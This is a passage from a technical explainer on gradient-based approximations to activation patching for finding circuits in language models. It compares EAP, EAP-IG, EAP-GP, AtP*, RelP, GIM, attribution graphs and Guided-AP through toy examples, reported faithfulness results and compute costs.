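With only five points, the average also depends on which points the program uses. Hanna and colleagues include the clean endpoint and leave out the corrupted one. In the toy example, the slopes at their five points are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.4 and the scores are −0.6 and −0.2. Including the corrupted endpoint instead of the clean one gives slopes of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the average is 0.6 and the scores are −0.9 and −0.3. The scores add up to −0.8 with their points and −1.2 with the other set, while the true value is −1.

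Cheng and colleagues avoided this bias in their study of refusal steering by using the midpoint rule, which takes the same amount of computation. It divides the path into equal intervals and takes the gradient at the middle of each, so five steps would use blends that are 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% clean. For a smooth function, doubling the number of steps cuts the midpoint rule's error to about a quarter, but only halves the error of a rule that uses one endpoint of each interval.

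The table shows both rules applied to the toy example and to the small cases used earlier to test the first-order estimate. In each row, the varying quantity (an attention score, X, or the difference between two logits) is assumed to move evenly from its clean value to its corrupted value.

| Case | Exact change | Clean gradient only | Five points, ending at the clean input | Five midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
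| min(a + b, 1), a and b both fall to 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 or −1.2 |
| Attention weight of 0.999, score falls by 10 | −0.96 | −0.01 | −0.90 | −0.96 |
| Attention weight of 0.9, score falls by 10 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.97 | −0.91 |
| 20X², X falls from 3 to 0 | −180 | −360 | −216 | −180 |
| KL divergence, 80% and 20% become 50% each | 0.19 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Averaging corrects for both flat regions and curvature. The attention weight of 0.999 barely responds to a small change in its score, but three of the five blended points lie on the steeper part of the curve, so the average recovers most of the drop. For 20X², the gradient falls steadily from 120 to 0 along the path, so the average gives a much better estimate than the gradient at either end. With a starting weight of 0.9, where the one-step correction failed badly, averaging gives an estimate close to the exact answer.

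The midpoint rule has no advantage in the toy example because M has a sharp corner at a sum of 1 and the third midpoint falls exactly on it. The slope there is undefined, so the result depends on whether the program treats it as 1 or 0.

Hanna and colleagues tested between 2 and 50 steps on IOI, Greater-Than and gender bias. With two steps, the Greater-Than circuits were unfaithful, but with three or more, the circuits for all three tasks preserved the model's behaviour about equally well. They chose five to leave a margin. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend far more, between 20 and 300. Hanna and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why fewer steps were enough. Finding a circuit may only require scores good enough to select the right edges. Also, two matched prompts probably produce much more similar internal values than a photograph and a black image do, so the average has less distance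 to cover.

### Why KL divergence becomes usable

EAP fails when the metric is KL divergence from the clean output, because the gradient of that metric is zero on the clean run. On a blended input, the model's output differs from the clean output, so the gradient is generally not zero. In the last row of the table, the exact effect is 0.19. EAP gives 0, and the five-point average gives 0.15.

The fifth point in Hanna and colleagues' rule is the clean input, where the gradient of the divergence is still zero. Only four of the five runs contribute, so dividing by five makes the score too low. This lowers all edge scores by the same factor within one application of the method, so it does not by itself change their order.

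### Blending inputs or blending a node's output

Completeness does not carry over from integrated gradients to most edge scores in EAP-IG. It depends on moving a quantity in a straight line and multiplying the average gradient by the difference in that same quantity. EAP-IG moves the embeddings in a straight line but multiplies by the difference in the output of node u, which usually follows a curve.

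In a chain with a single route, EAP-IG's score can differ from an edge's exact effect. Let the embedding be one number t, which is 0 on the corrupted input and 1 on the clean one. Node u outputs t², and M is the square of u's output. Corrupting the edge out of u lowers M from 1 to 0, so its exact effect is −1. The gradient of M with respect to u's output is 2t², which averages 2/3 over the path, so EAP-IG gives the edge a score of −2/3 even with infinitely many steps. The two differ because the average gives equal weight to gradients near the corrupted input, where u's output hardly changes, and those near the clean input, where it changes quickly.

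The edges that leave the embedding are an exception. Their signal does move in a straight line, so their scores add up to M(x′) − M(x), the full difference in M between the two prompts. In the chain, the edge from the embedding to u gets the correct score of −1.

The alternative is to move only u's output in a straight line and leave the rest of the run clean. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* for circuits of sparse autoencoder features. They set a feature to ten values, from its corrupted activation up to but not including its clean one, and summed the gradients. They used this averaging only to score features. To score edges, they multiplied gradients taken at the clean values. Hanna and colleagues adapted the averaging to edges to compare it with their own method.

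When u's output moves in a straight line, completeness applies to u. As in EAP, the scores of u's outgoing edges add up to the estimate for u as a whole, and with integrated gradients that estimate is exact:

Σᵥ score(u, v) = M(x, with u's output corrupted) − M(x).

The right-hand side is the exact effect of patching the whole node u. For head 6 of layer 8, the S-Inhibition Head followed earlier, the scores of its 113 outgoing edges would add up to the change in M from corrupting the head. The equality holds in the limit of many steps, and only if the gradients include the effect of layer normalisation instead of treating its scale as fixed.

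The individual edge scores can still differ from the exact edge effects. If a and b in the toy example carry signals from two different nodes, moving each node separately gives the correct values of −0.5 and 0. But if both edges leave the same node, they move together and score −0.75 and −0.25, as when the inputs are blended. Completeness guarantees that these scores sum to −1, but not that each edge gets the correct share. Moving the signal on one edge at a time would give each edge's exact effect, but this takes several forward and backward passes per edge, whereas patching the edge directly takes one forward pass.

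Blending outputs is also slower. If a program blends the outputs of two nodes at once and one node feeds the other, it no longer measures the later node's effect in an otherwise clean run. The program must therefore process each group of mutually independent nodes separately. GPT-2 small has 25 such groups (the embedding, 12 layers of heads and 12 MLPs), so five steps require 125 forward and backward passes, compared with five when blending inputs. Hanna and colleagues found that the slower method's circuits were about as faithful as those from EAP-IG on the six tasks they tested.

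They also tried a faster version from AutoCircuit, Miller and colleagues' software for finding circuits. This version blends all the nodes' outputs with their corrupted values in the same run. Each node then receives a mixture of several blends, so the completeness result for single nodes no longer applies. EAP-IG produced more faithful circuits than this version on every task except IOI.

The most informative comparison was with a simpler method that has no intermediate points. It averages only the gradients at the clean and corrupted inputs:

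score(u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ½ [∇ᵥM(x) + ∇ᵥM(x′)].

EAP-IG did better than this baseline only on subject–verb agreement. The average of the two end gradients is exact for a quadratic function such as 20X², and in the toy example it is 0.5, the same as the full integral. But it fails when M is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. For the attention weight of 0.999, it predicts a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.96. The baseline's strong results suggest that much of EAP-IG's improvement over EAP comes from including a gradient from any input other than the clean one. They also mean that the abnormal blended inputs are not essential, though there is no sign that they do much harm.

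### Results on six tasks

In 2024, Hanna and colleagues tested whether the new scores produced better circuits in GPT-2 small. They scored all 32,491 edges with EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching, and built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, or up to 2,000 when no smaller circuit worked. They then gave every edge outside the circuit its corrupted value and measured faithfulness. A faithfulness of 0 matches the model's performance on corrupted prompts, and 1 matches its performance on clean ones. They aimed for at least 0.85 with 1% to 2% of the edges.

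In the Capital–Country task, the prompt is "Tirana, the capital of" and the model should continue with "Albania". The corrupted prompt names a different capital. In the Hypernymy task, the prompt is "diamonds, and other" and the model should name the wider category, such as "gems". The corrupted prompt names an item from another category, such as cars. This task is hard for GPT-2 small, so the experiments use only the 198 prompts on which the model showed a clear preference for the right answers.

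| Task | EAP-IG compared with EAP | Exact patching |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | No clear gain; both level off near 0.6 | Much better, soon above 0.8 |
| Gender bias | No clear gain; both reach more than 0.8 | Better in circuits of up to 500 edges |
| Greater-Than | About 0.1 higher in small circuits | No clear advantage |
| Capital–Country | At least 0.2 higher at every size | No clear advantage |
| Subject–verb agreement | Far higher; EAP stays at 0 below 1,000 edges | Also avoids EAP's failure |
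| Hypernymy | Far higher, and the gap grows with size | Less faithful than EAP-IG with KL divergence |

EAP failed on subject–verb agreement largely because it missed one edge, from the input embedding to the MLP in layer 0. The circuit needs this edge to work, and every other method gave it a high score. EAP also selected many heads without selecting any edge into them. Such heads receive only corrupted input and contribute nothing to the circuit, so the researchers removed them. At 100 and 200 edges, this pruning left EAP with no circuit. At 1,000 edges, it left 807 edges for EAP, 916 for EAP-IG and 970 for EAP-IG with KL divergence.

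Marks and colleagues found a similar weakness in a different model, Pythia-70M. The single-gradient estimate was accurate for most sparse features, but it underestimated effects in the layer 0 MLP and the early residual stream, where averaging improved the estimates significantly. The effects of early components pass through the most layers before reaching the output, so M can respond to them more nonlinearly. The two results may therefore have the same cause.

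Averaging does not always close the gap to exact patching, as the results on IOI and gender bias show. On IOI, the gap appeared when the scores used the logit difference but not when they used KL divergence, so the choice of metric is at least part of the problem.

On Hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, while EAP reached only about half that, and both versions of exact patching did worse than EAP-IG. A gradient method can beat exact patching here because exact patching measures each edge's effect separately, and the edges with the largest individual effects don't necessarily form the best circuit. But Hanna and colleagues warn that the circuit may also score high because it leaves out heads that work against the right answer.

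The researchers repeated the comparison in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B, with 100 examples per task and no exact patching. Wherever the methods differed noticeably, EAP-IG was more faithful than EAP. The complete failure on subject–verb agreement did not recur, but the researchers did not test the smallest circuits in these models.

### Better correlation without smaller errors

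Hanna and colleagues tested whether these results arise because EAP-IG estimates the exact effects more accurately than EAP, and found mixed evidence. EAP-IG's scores had a Pearson correlation above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task, and EAP's correlation was always lower. But EAP-IG's average error was not consistently smaller than EAP's, and the difference between their average errors was tiny compared with the errors themselves.

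These findings are compatible because correlation ignores scale. If every score were twice the true effect, the correlation would be 1 and the errors would still be large. Pearson correlation also depends heavily on the few edges with large effects, whereas the average error includes tens of thousands of edges that have little effect.

The rankings show the same pattern. Kendall's correlation with exact patching, which compares the order of every pair of edges, was significantly higher for EAP than for EAP-IG. But most pairs consist of two nearly irrelevant edges, whose order doesn't affect a small circuit. When the researchers compared only the top edges in each ranking, EAP-IG agreed with exact patching more than EAP did, but generally only for lists of up to about 50 edges.

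Hanna and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG works better because it correctly scores a few edges that are critical to performance. The edge from the embedding to the layer 0 MLP is the clearest case. Finding such an edge requires only a gradient that isn't close to zero, rather than a precise integral, which explains why three steps were enough. Because the improvement comes from so few edges, a faithful EAP-IG circuit is weak evidence that a typical edge's score is accurate.

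### Bending the path around flat regions

When gradients are averaged at a few points along a straight line, several of those points can still fall where M is flat. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined an edge in GPT-2 small on IOI and found that the gradient stayed close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. They argue that gradients from these regions make the scores unreliable, and propose a path that depends on the model.

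Their method, edge attribution patching with GradPath (EAP-GP), starts at the clean activation and repeatedly moves in the direction that brings the model's output closest to its corrupted output. Write γⱼ for the activation after j steps, G(γⱼ) for the model's output with that activation in place, and gⱼ for the gradient of the squared distance ‖G(γⱼ) − G(z′ᵤ)‖² with respect to γⱼ. The next point is

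γⱼ₊₁ = γⱼ − gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖.

EAP-GP averages the gradients at v over these points and multiplies the average by the difference between u's corrupted and clean outputs, as EAP-IG does. It also uses five steps by default.

EAP-GP produced more faithful circuits than EAP and EAP-IG did on six tasks in GPT-2 small, with the largest gain on IOI. The table gives the results for circuits that keep 2.5% of the edges.

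| Method | IOI faithfulness | IOI time | Greater-Than faithfulness | Greater-Than time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

EAP-GP takes nearly five times as long as EAP-IG, partly because finding each new point requires another forward and backward pass. In some cases, using more than five steps made the circuits less faithful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the gradient's direction becomes unstable near the corrupted activation, so later steps add mostly noise.

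EAP-GP has a weaker theoretical basis than integrated gradients. M does not change along flat stretches of a path, so they should contribute nothing to the integral. They cause errors only when too few points cover the rest of the path, and more points or the midpoint rule would address that. A curved path also preserves completeness only if each gradient is multiplied by the rate at which the path is moving, but EAP-GP takes a plain average. If all its points in the toy example lay where the slope is 1, the scores would be −1.5 and −0.5, which add up to twice the joint effect. Each step also has a length of exactly 1, whatever the distance to the corrupted activation, so the update does not ensure that the path ends there.

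EAP-GP would fail if its starting point were completely flat. If the model's only output were the saturated M of the toy example, g₀ would be zero and the first step would be 0/0. A real model has many logits, which are unlikely to all be flat at once. These objections do not show that EAP-GP selects poor circuits, because EAP-IG's success does not depend on accurate scores.

An independent test in September 2026 did not reproduce the improvement. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) compares a GPT-2 small model given further ordinary training with one trained to resist small adversarial changes to its embeddings. To choose a method for this comparison, Elimadi first tested EAP-IG and EAP-GP on 200 IOI prompts, measuring the area under the curve of faithfulness against the logarithm of circuit size. A perfect score is about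 10.4, and the area can be negative because very small circuits often do worse than the corrupted model.

EAP-IG had an area of 0.87 in the ordinary model and 0.60 in the robust one, while EAP-GP had −0.97 and −0.70. EAP-IG was also ahead on Greater-Than, by 0.10 and 0.56. Selecting edges by score alone can leave a circuit with disconnected parts, so Elimadi repeated the test with a procedure that keeps every circuit connected. EAP-IG still did better in every case, and its lead on IOI grew.

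This result does not settle whether EAP-GP is worse. Elimadi found no public code for it and wrote a new implementation that uses one shared path starting from the input instead of a separate path for each node. The running times that Zhang and colleagues report are consistent with this shortcut, but Elimadi did not check the new code against their published results and could not rule out a bug. The two studies also corrupted the prompts differently. Zhang and colleagues replaced the repeated name with a third name, while Elimadi swapped the two original names.

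The difference in set-up may also affect how much improvement is possible. When the corrupted prompt swapped the names, EAP-IG's 1,000-edge circuit in Elimadi's ordinary model had a faithfulness of 0.87 on IOI, whereas Hanna and colleagues' circuits levelled off near 0.6 when the prompt introduced a third name. The comparison is not exact because Elimadi's model had received further training, but EAP-IG's weakness on IOI may be partly due to the use of a third name.

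## Changing the backward pass, and learning from a few exact measurements

EAP-IG and EAP-GP take gradients at several points, and the Hessian-vector-product correction adds second derivatives. Other methods change how the backward pass calculates derivatives at the clean input. Guided-AP keeps the backward pass unchanged, measures a few effects exactly, and uses the errors this reveals to correct the remaining estimates.

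| Method | What it changes | Error it targets | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtP\* | Recalculates attention after a patch and removes gradients one layer at a time | Saturated attention and cancellation | Nodes, with an untested version for edges |
| RelP | Replaces the slopes of normalisation, activation functions and gates | Unreliable local slopes | Mainly nodes |
| GIM | Alters gradients through softmax, normalisation and products | Parts that compensate for each other | Edges |
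| Attribution graphs | Replace the MLP layers and fix attention and normalisation | Non-linearity between features | Edges between features |
| Guided-AP | Adds a correction learned from exact patches | Errors that components or prompts share | Neurons and heads |

### AtP\*: recalculating attention and dropping layers

Kramár and colleagues designed AtP\* in 2024 to correct the two kinds of error they had found in Pythia-12B. The first occurs when a patch to a head's query or key moves the attention weights out of a flat region of the softmax. AtP\* calculates the new weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the computation after them. If s is the vector of attention weights, the new score for a query is

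score = (s_patched − s_clean) · ∂M/∂s.

The program computes s_patched from the corrupted query and the clean keys. For the saturated attention weight in the earlier example, AtP\* uses the full drop of 0.96 instead of the gradient's 0.01.

Keys take more work because each key affects the attention weights at its own position and all later ones. But patching a key changes only one score at each of those positions, so the other weights keep their proportions. The program can find the patched key's new weight by adding the change in score to the weight's log-odds. For example, a weight of 0.999 has log-odds of 6.9. If the score falls by 10, the log-odds fall to −3.1, which gives a weight of 0.043. The calculation for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

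The second correction, GradDrop, deals with opposing routes that nearly cancel. It repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero, and combines the results:

score = (1/(L − 1)) · Σ |estimate without layer ℓ|, for ℓ = 1 to L.

In the earlier example of cancellation, the estimates were −1.0 for the direct route and +0.99 for the route through later heads, so the score was −0.01 when the exact effect was −0.1. If the model has 12 layers and those heads are all in one of them, removing that layer leaves an estimate of −1.0. Removing the node's own layer gives zero, and removing any of the other ten leaves −0.01. The GradDrop score is therefore (1.0 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.1. It matches the size of the exact effect only by coincidence. The score just needs to be high enough for a researcher to check the node with an exact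 patch. It also loses the sign, so it cannot show whether the node supports or opposes the preference.

Kramár and colleagues tested how well the method finds the nodes with the largest exact effects. They worked down each ranking, patching each node exactly, and counted the forward passes needed to find the top nodes. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching did better than methods that patch nodes in groups, and AtP\* did better still. For attention nodes on a prompt about a city's country, most of the improvement came from recalculating attention.

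GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, which already reduces cancellation. They recommend the full AtP\* for single prompt pairs. For sets of prompts, they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons and only the attention correction for attention nodes. These tests compared rankings, so they do not show whether AtP\* estimates the size of each effect correctly. AtP\* also did notably worse on IOI when the researchers patched clean values into a corrupted run, and they could not explain why.

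Kramár and colleagues also outlined a version of AtP\* for edges and calculated its cost, but did not test its accuracy. It would address the saturation that can hide the edge from an S-Inhibition Head to a Name Mover's queries. Each sending node changes a head's query differently, so the program must recalculate attention separately for each edge. For the 16-token IOI sentence in GPT-2 small, their formula implies that edges into queries and keys need about 8.5 times as much arithmetic. Edge AtP\* also recalculates the activation functions for edges into MLP layers. It omits GradDrop because a researcher can find opposing routes after node v by looking at the edges that leave v.

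### RelP: relevance in place of gradients

Relevance patching (RelP), which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the difference between corrupted and clean outputs but replaces the gradient with a coefficient ρ:

score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ρᵤ.

The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, a 2015 method for explaining a network's output. That method passes the output backwards and divides it among each layer's inputs, with rules designed to keep the total constant. In practice, a program runs an ordinary backward pass but treats some quantities as constants:

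- Layer normalisation: the scaling factor is a constant.
- Activation functions: GELU, the function in GPT-2's MLPs, has the form x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) lies between 0 and 1. RelP treats Φ(x) as a constant, so the slope becomes Φ(x).
- Gated MLPs, which multiply two signals together: the gradient is halved so that it does not count their joint effect twice.

Linear operations keep their ordinary gradients. In these experiments, attention did too, so RelP did not correct for saturated attention.

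The table shows how the activation rule changes the estimate for a single GELU.

| Change in x | Exact change in output | Gradient estimate | RelP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 to 0 | 0.170 | 0.001 | 0.170 |
| −0.75 to 1 | 1.011 | 0.001 | 0.397 |
| 2 to 1.9 | −0.109 | −0.109 | −0.098 |

GELU is nearly flat at −0.75, so the gradient misses the first two changes. RelP uses the slope of the line from the origin to the current point, which gives the exact answer when x changes to zero. The slope does not depend on the corrupted value, and RelP is less accurate than the gradient for the small change in the last row.

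Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with exact patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of IOI prompts with the two names swapped. They scored the residual stream and the outputs of attention and MLP layers, not edges. RelP had a higher correlation with the exact effects in 23 of 24 comparisons. The table gives the correlations for five of the models, with attribution patching first and RelP second.

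| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501, 0.948 | 0.879, 0.903 | 0.695, 0.874 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |

RelP improves on the ordinary gradient most for MLP outputs. It does worse only for attention outputs in GPT-2 small, where the ordinary gradient is already accurate. RelP is least accurate in the largest model, Qwen2-7B. These correlations come from a single task and do not show whether the scores have the right scale.

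RelP needs only one backward pass, so it could replace integrated gradients with less computation. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that the two methods produced about equally faithful circuits of sparse features for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested the substitution in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). On four agreement tasks, they selected nodes using 300 prompt pairs per task and evaluated the circuits on 40 others. RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost all settings, with one backward pass instead of ten. About 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness. RelP did not improve results for sparse features of the residual stream.

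Unlike the original study, Arora and colleagues also treated the attention weights as constants, so any effect through a head's queries or keys gets a score of zero. On IOI, this would remove the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers' queries. The agreement results therefore do not show that this version would work on tasks where the main signal changes where heads attend.

### Attribution graphs: exact edges in a replacement model

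If every operation between two nodes were linear, the gradient would give the exact effect of one on the other. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues used this fact in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), which introduced attribution graphs. The nodes in these graphs are mainly features, learned units meant to represent recognisable concepts. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP layers with only a few features active at a time.

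To explain one prompt, the researchers build a replacement model in which the transcoder takes the place of the MLP layers. They fix the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the original run, and add constant error terms to make up for what the transcoder fails to reproduce. The replacement then gives the same output as the original on this prompt.

With attention and normalisation fixed, a feature's input is a weighted sum of the earlier features' activations. For a feature t,

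input to t = Σₛ aₛ · w(s, t) + constants,

where aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s and w(s, t) is the total weight of the linear routes from s to t. The score of the edge from s to t is aₛ · w(s, t). If two features with activations of 2 and 3 reach t with weights of 0.5 and −0.2, their edges score 1.0 and −0.6, and the input to t is 0.4. Removing the first feature lowers that input by exactly 1.0.

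This score measures how much one feature contributes to the next feature's input, whereas EAP estimates how much an edge contributes to M through all later computation. The feature-to-feature score is exact for the next feature's input, but not necessarily for its output. If t outputs zero whenever its input is negative, removing the first feature lowers t's input by 1.0 but its output by only 0.4, from 0.4 to 0.

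The approximation error is now in the replacement model instead of the edge scores. The error terms make the replacement's output match the original's on one prompt, but they do not explain that output. The replacement may also respond differently from the original when a researcher changes a feature. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph leaves out how they were computed. For the IOI sentence, such a graph could show a Name Mover carrying information from "Mary" to the output, but not the signal that made it attend to "Mary" instead of "John".

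Arora and colleagues avoid the transcoder by using the model's own MLP neurons as nodes. They apply linear rules only when calculating scores, and evaluate the resulting circuits in the original model. They repeated a case study from earlier work on transcoders, in which a model names the capital of the state containing a given city. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found small groups of neurons for intermediate steps such as going from the city to its state, and steering these neurons changed the model's answer. Using neurons removes the error from learned features, but the scores still omit changes in attention.

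### GIM: allowing for parts that compensate

Gradient interaction modifications (GIM), a method from Edin and colleagues, scores edges with the EAP formula but replaces the ordinary backward pass, changing how gradients pass through attention. It is designed to estimate the effect of changing several interacting parts together, which can differ greatly from the effect of changing one alone.

The first change concerns the softmax. Two tokens with similar values can compensate for each other, so lowering one token's score hardly affects the head's output. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They found it in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset.

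During the backward pass, GIM recalculates the attention weights at a temperature of 2, which means dividing all scores by 2 before the softmax. This makes the weights more even, so tokens that received little attention have more influence on the gradient. Suppose three tokens have scores of 0, 0 and −4 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The third token's weight rises from 0.9% at the normal temperature to 6.3% at a temperature of 2. The table shows how this changes the estimate when a score falls by 10.

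| Quantity | Fall in the head's output |
|---|---|
| Exact effect of lowering the first score alone | 0.009 |
| Ordinary gradient estimate for the first score | 0.045 |
| Estimate for the first score at temperature 2 | 0.15–0.30, depending on how the code scales the gradient |
| Exact effect of lowering the first two scores together | 0.99 |

The higher temperature moves the estimate towards the joint effect and away from the individual effect.

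The second change treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant, as RelP does. Otherwise, when one component's output shrinks, normalisation enlarges the others, which partly masks the reduction.

The third change halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals: queries by keys, attention weights by values, and the two signals in a gated MLP. This corrects the earlier example of 20X², where the gradient estimate was twice the true fall, but only because X falls to zero there. If X falls from 3 to 2, the product falls by 100, while the ordinary estimate is 120 and the halved estimate is 60. Halving can also make the score less accurate for an edge that enters only a head's queries. Patching that edge leaves the keys unchanged, so their product with the queries isn't overcounted. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that halving is too coarse when a component affects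 one factor more than the other.

GIM nevertheless selected better edges than EAP-IG on one of MIB's two measures, CPR, which summarises faithfulness over many circuit sizes. GIM averaged 2.13 on CPR, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP, and it beat EAP-IG on every combination of model and task. For IOI in GPT-2 small, it scored 2.24, close to the 2.30 from exact edge patching. On the other measure, CMD, GIM was comparable to EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues ranked edges by signed scores for CPR and by absolute scores for CMD, so they suggest that GIM's main advantage may be that it better separates supporting edges from opposing ones.

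It is less clear which of the three changes is responsible for GIM's success. Edin and colleagues removed them one at a time only in a test that needed less compute, which scored input tokens instead of edges. One measure was how much the model's prediction worsened when they removed the highest-scoring tokens. On the question-answering dataset BoolQ, the average over five models was 0.66 for full GIM, 0.31 without halving, 0.47 without fixed normalisation and 0.66 without the temperature change. On the other five datasets, too, removing the halving lowered the score much more than removing the temperature change. If the same holds for edges, attention self-repair explains little of GIM's success.

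### Why GIM did worse on individual heads

When Zhang and Wang tested GIM on individual attention heads, however, it was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. For IOI in GPT-2 small, GIM's average error on the five most important heads was 55% of the range of exact effects, compared with 18% for attribution patching. In Llama 3.1 8B, the errors were 31% and 20%. The exception was Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, where GIM reduced the error slightly but was still worse at identifying the top heads.

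Zhang and Wang attribute the difference to the methods' aims. Their test compares each score with the effect of patching one head while all others stay clean. GIM is meant to estimate joint effects, so it can give a high score to a head whose individual effect is small because another head compensates for it. That high score counts as an error in their test.

The same score can be useful for building a circuit, because testing a circuit means ablating all the edges outside it at once. A score that overestimates the effect of patching one edge alone may still lead to a better circuit, as with edge b in the saturated toy example.

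Joint effects are not always the right target either. Edin and colleagues assume that a change will affect all the interacting attention scores, but acknowledge that this may be false for some inputs and models. The difference in aims may not fully explain the result. Halving changes the size of the scores, which would increase the error on heads even if no parts compensated for each other. Zhang and Wang's comparison does not separate these two causes.

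### Guided-AP: correcting estimates with exact measurements

All the methods above rely on rules chosen in advance. Exact patches can measure their errors on the model and prompts under study. Kramár and colleagues used exact patches to bound the effects that AtP\* could have missed. They patched random subsets of nodes and, for each node, compared the average effect of the subsets that contained it with the average effect of those that did not. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on the effects of nodes outside the top of the ranking. The test works best when the effects of separate nodes roughly add up, so strong interactions can bias it.

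In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues went further with Guided-AP, which they describe in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. It uses exact patches to correct estimates for components that nobody has measured. On a single prompt, it works as follows:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron in a layer with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of their estimates, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch a few neurons from each group exactly.
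3. Subtract each estimate from its exact effect, and find the median of these errors.
4. Spend the remaining exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Use the exact effect for every measured neuron, and add the median error to every other estimate.

This works when most errors on a prompt have the same sign and similar sizes. Suppose five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50. The median is 0.03, a reasonable correction for most neurons, but the one large error raises the mean to 0.124. The median gave better results than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task that the researchers tested.

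With 256 exact patches per layer in Gemma 2 9B, Guided-AP reduced the average error by 17% on IOI, 20% on subject–verb agreement and 26% on factual completion. These reductions are relative to a strong alternative that uses the same running time to exactly patch the neurons with the largest estimates and leaves the other estimates uncorrected. The reductions were 11–24% in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B.

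The sample has to be representative of the unmeasured neurons. When the researchers instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the correction increased the average error in eight of nine cases and nearly doubled it on IOI in Gemma.

A lower average error also doesn't necessarily change which neurons look important. Both Guided-AP and the alternative already found nearly all of the ten largest effects, and adding the same number to every unmeasured estimate leaves their signed order unchanged. The benefit depends on the task. On IOI in Gemma, Guided-AP was 7.9 times faster than checking more neurons at reaching an average error of 1%. On subject–verb agreement, checking 32 neurons was enough and took about a third as long as Guided-AP. On factual completion, Guided-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.2%.

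A second version corrects average effects over many prompts. It measures the effects of some attention heads exactly on a set of calibration prompts, then adds each head's average error to its average estimate on new prompts. For factual completion in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this reduced the error of the averages by 75–79%, with no exact patches on the new prompts. These figures are not comparable with the 17–26% on single prompts, because the baseline here is uncorrected attribution patching. The researchers measured only 13–18% of the heads, which fits their finding that a few components can account for most of the error.

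The correction helps a head only if it has the same sign as the head's true average error and is less than twice as large. On IOI in Qwen2.5, it increased the average error by 52%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to biased sampling, because they chose which heads to measure on each calibration prompt by the size of the heads' estimates. A head's errors on prompts where its estimate is large may differ from its errors on other prompts. For subject–verb agreement, they found no reliable improvement in the averages.

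Calibration errors can also guide which heads to patch exactly on each new prompt, but this was unreliable with few patches. With 16 patches per prompt, this method reduced the error on IOI by 12% in Qwen3 but increased it by 29% in Qwen2.5, compared with patching the heads with the largest estimates.

Guided-AP could in principle correct edge scores, since a researcher can measure the exact effects of a sample of edges by patching them. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on neurons and heads, and they warn that accurate estimates for isolated components do not guarantee a faithful circuit.

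## What the methods cost in computation and memory

The time researchers save by estimating edge effects instead of measuring them depends on the number of passes, memory, and the program they use. The choice of program can matter as much as the choice of method.

### Passes for one pair of prompts

The table counts the passes each method needs to score every edge on one pair of prompts, with m = 5 steps for EAP-IG. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so 1,057 nodes write to its residual stream. It has 1,592,881 edges, counted in the same way as for GPT-2 small. Counting this way also gives 179,749 edges for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the figure Zhang and Wang report.

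| Method | Passes needed | Total, GPT-2 small | Total, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 1 forward per edge, plus 2 | 32,493 | 1,592,883 |
| EAP | 2 forward, 1 backward | 3 | 3 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | m + 2 forward, m backward | 12 | 12 |
| EAP-IG, blending node outputs | m forward and m backward per group of parallel nodes, plus 2 forward | 252 | 652 |

With the weights fixed, a backward pass takes roughly as much arithmetic as a forward pass. EAP therefore takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, and exact patching in GPT-2 small takes about 10,800 times as much as EAP.

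By this count, EAP-IG is four times slower than EAP, not five times as Hanna and colleagues describe, because it collects the clean and corrupted outputs only once. Its measured running time was 3.8 to 3.9 times that of EAP in the EAP-GP experiments on GPT-2 small, and 3.1 times in Zhang and Wang's experiments.

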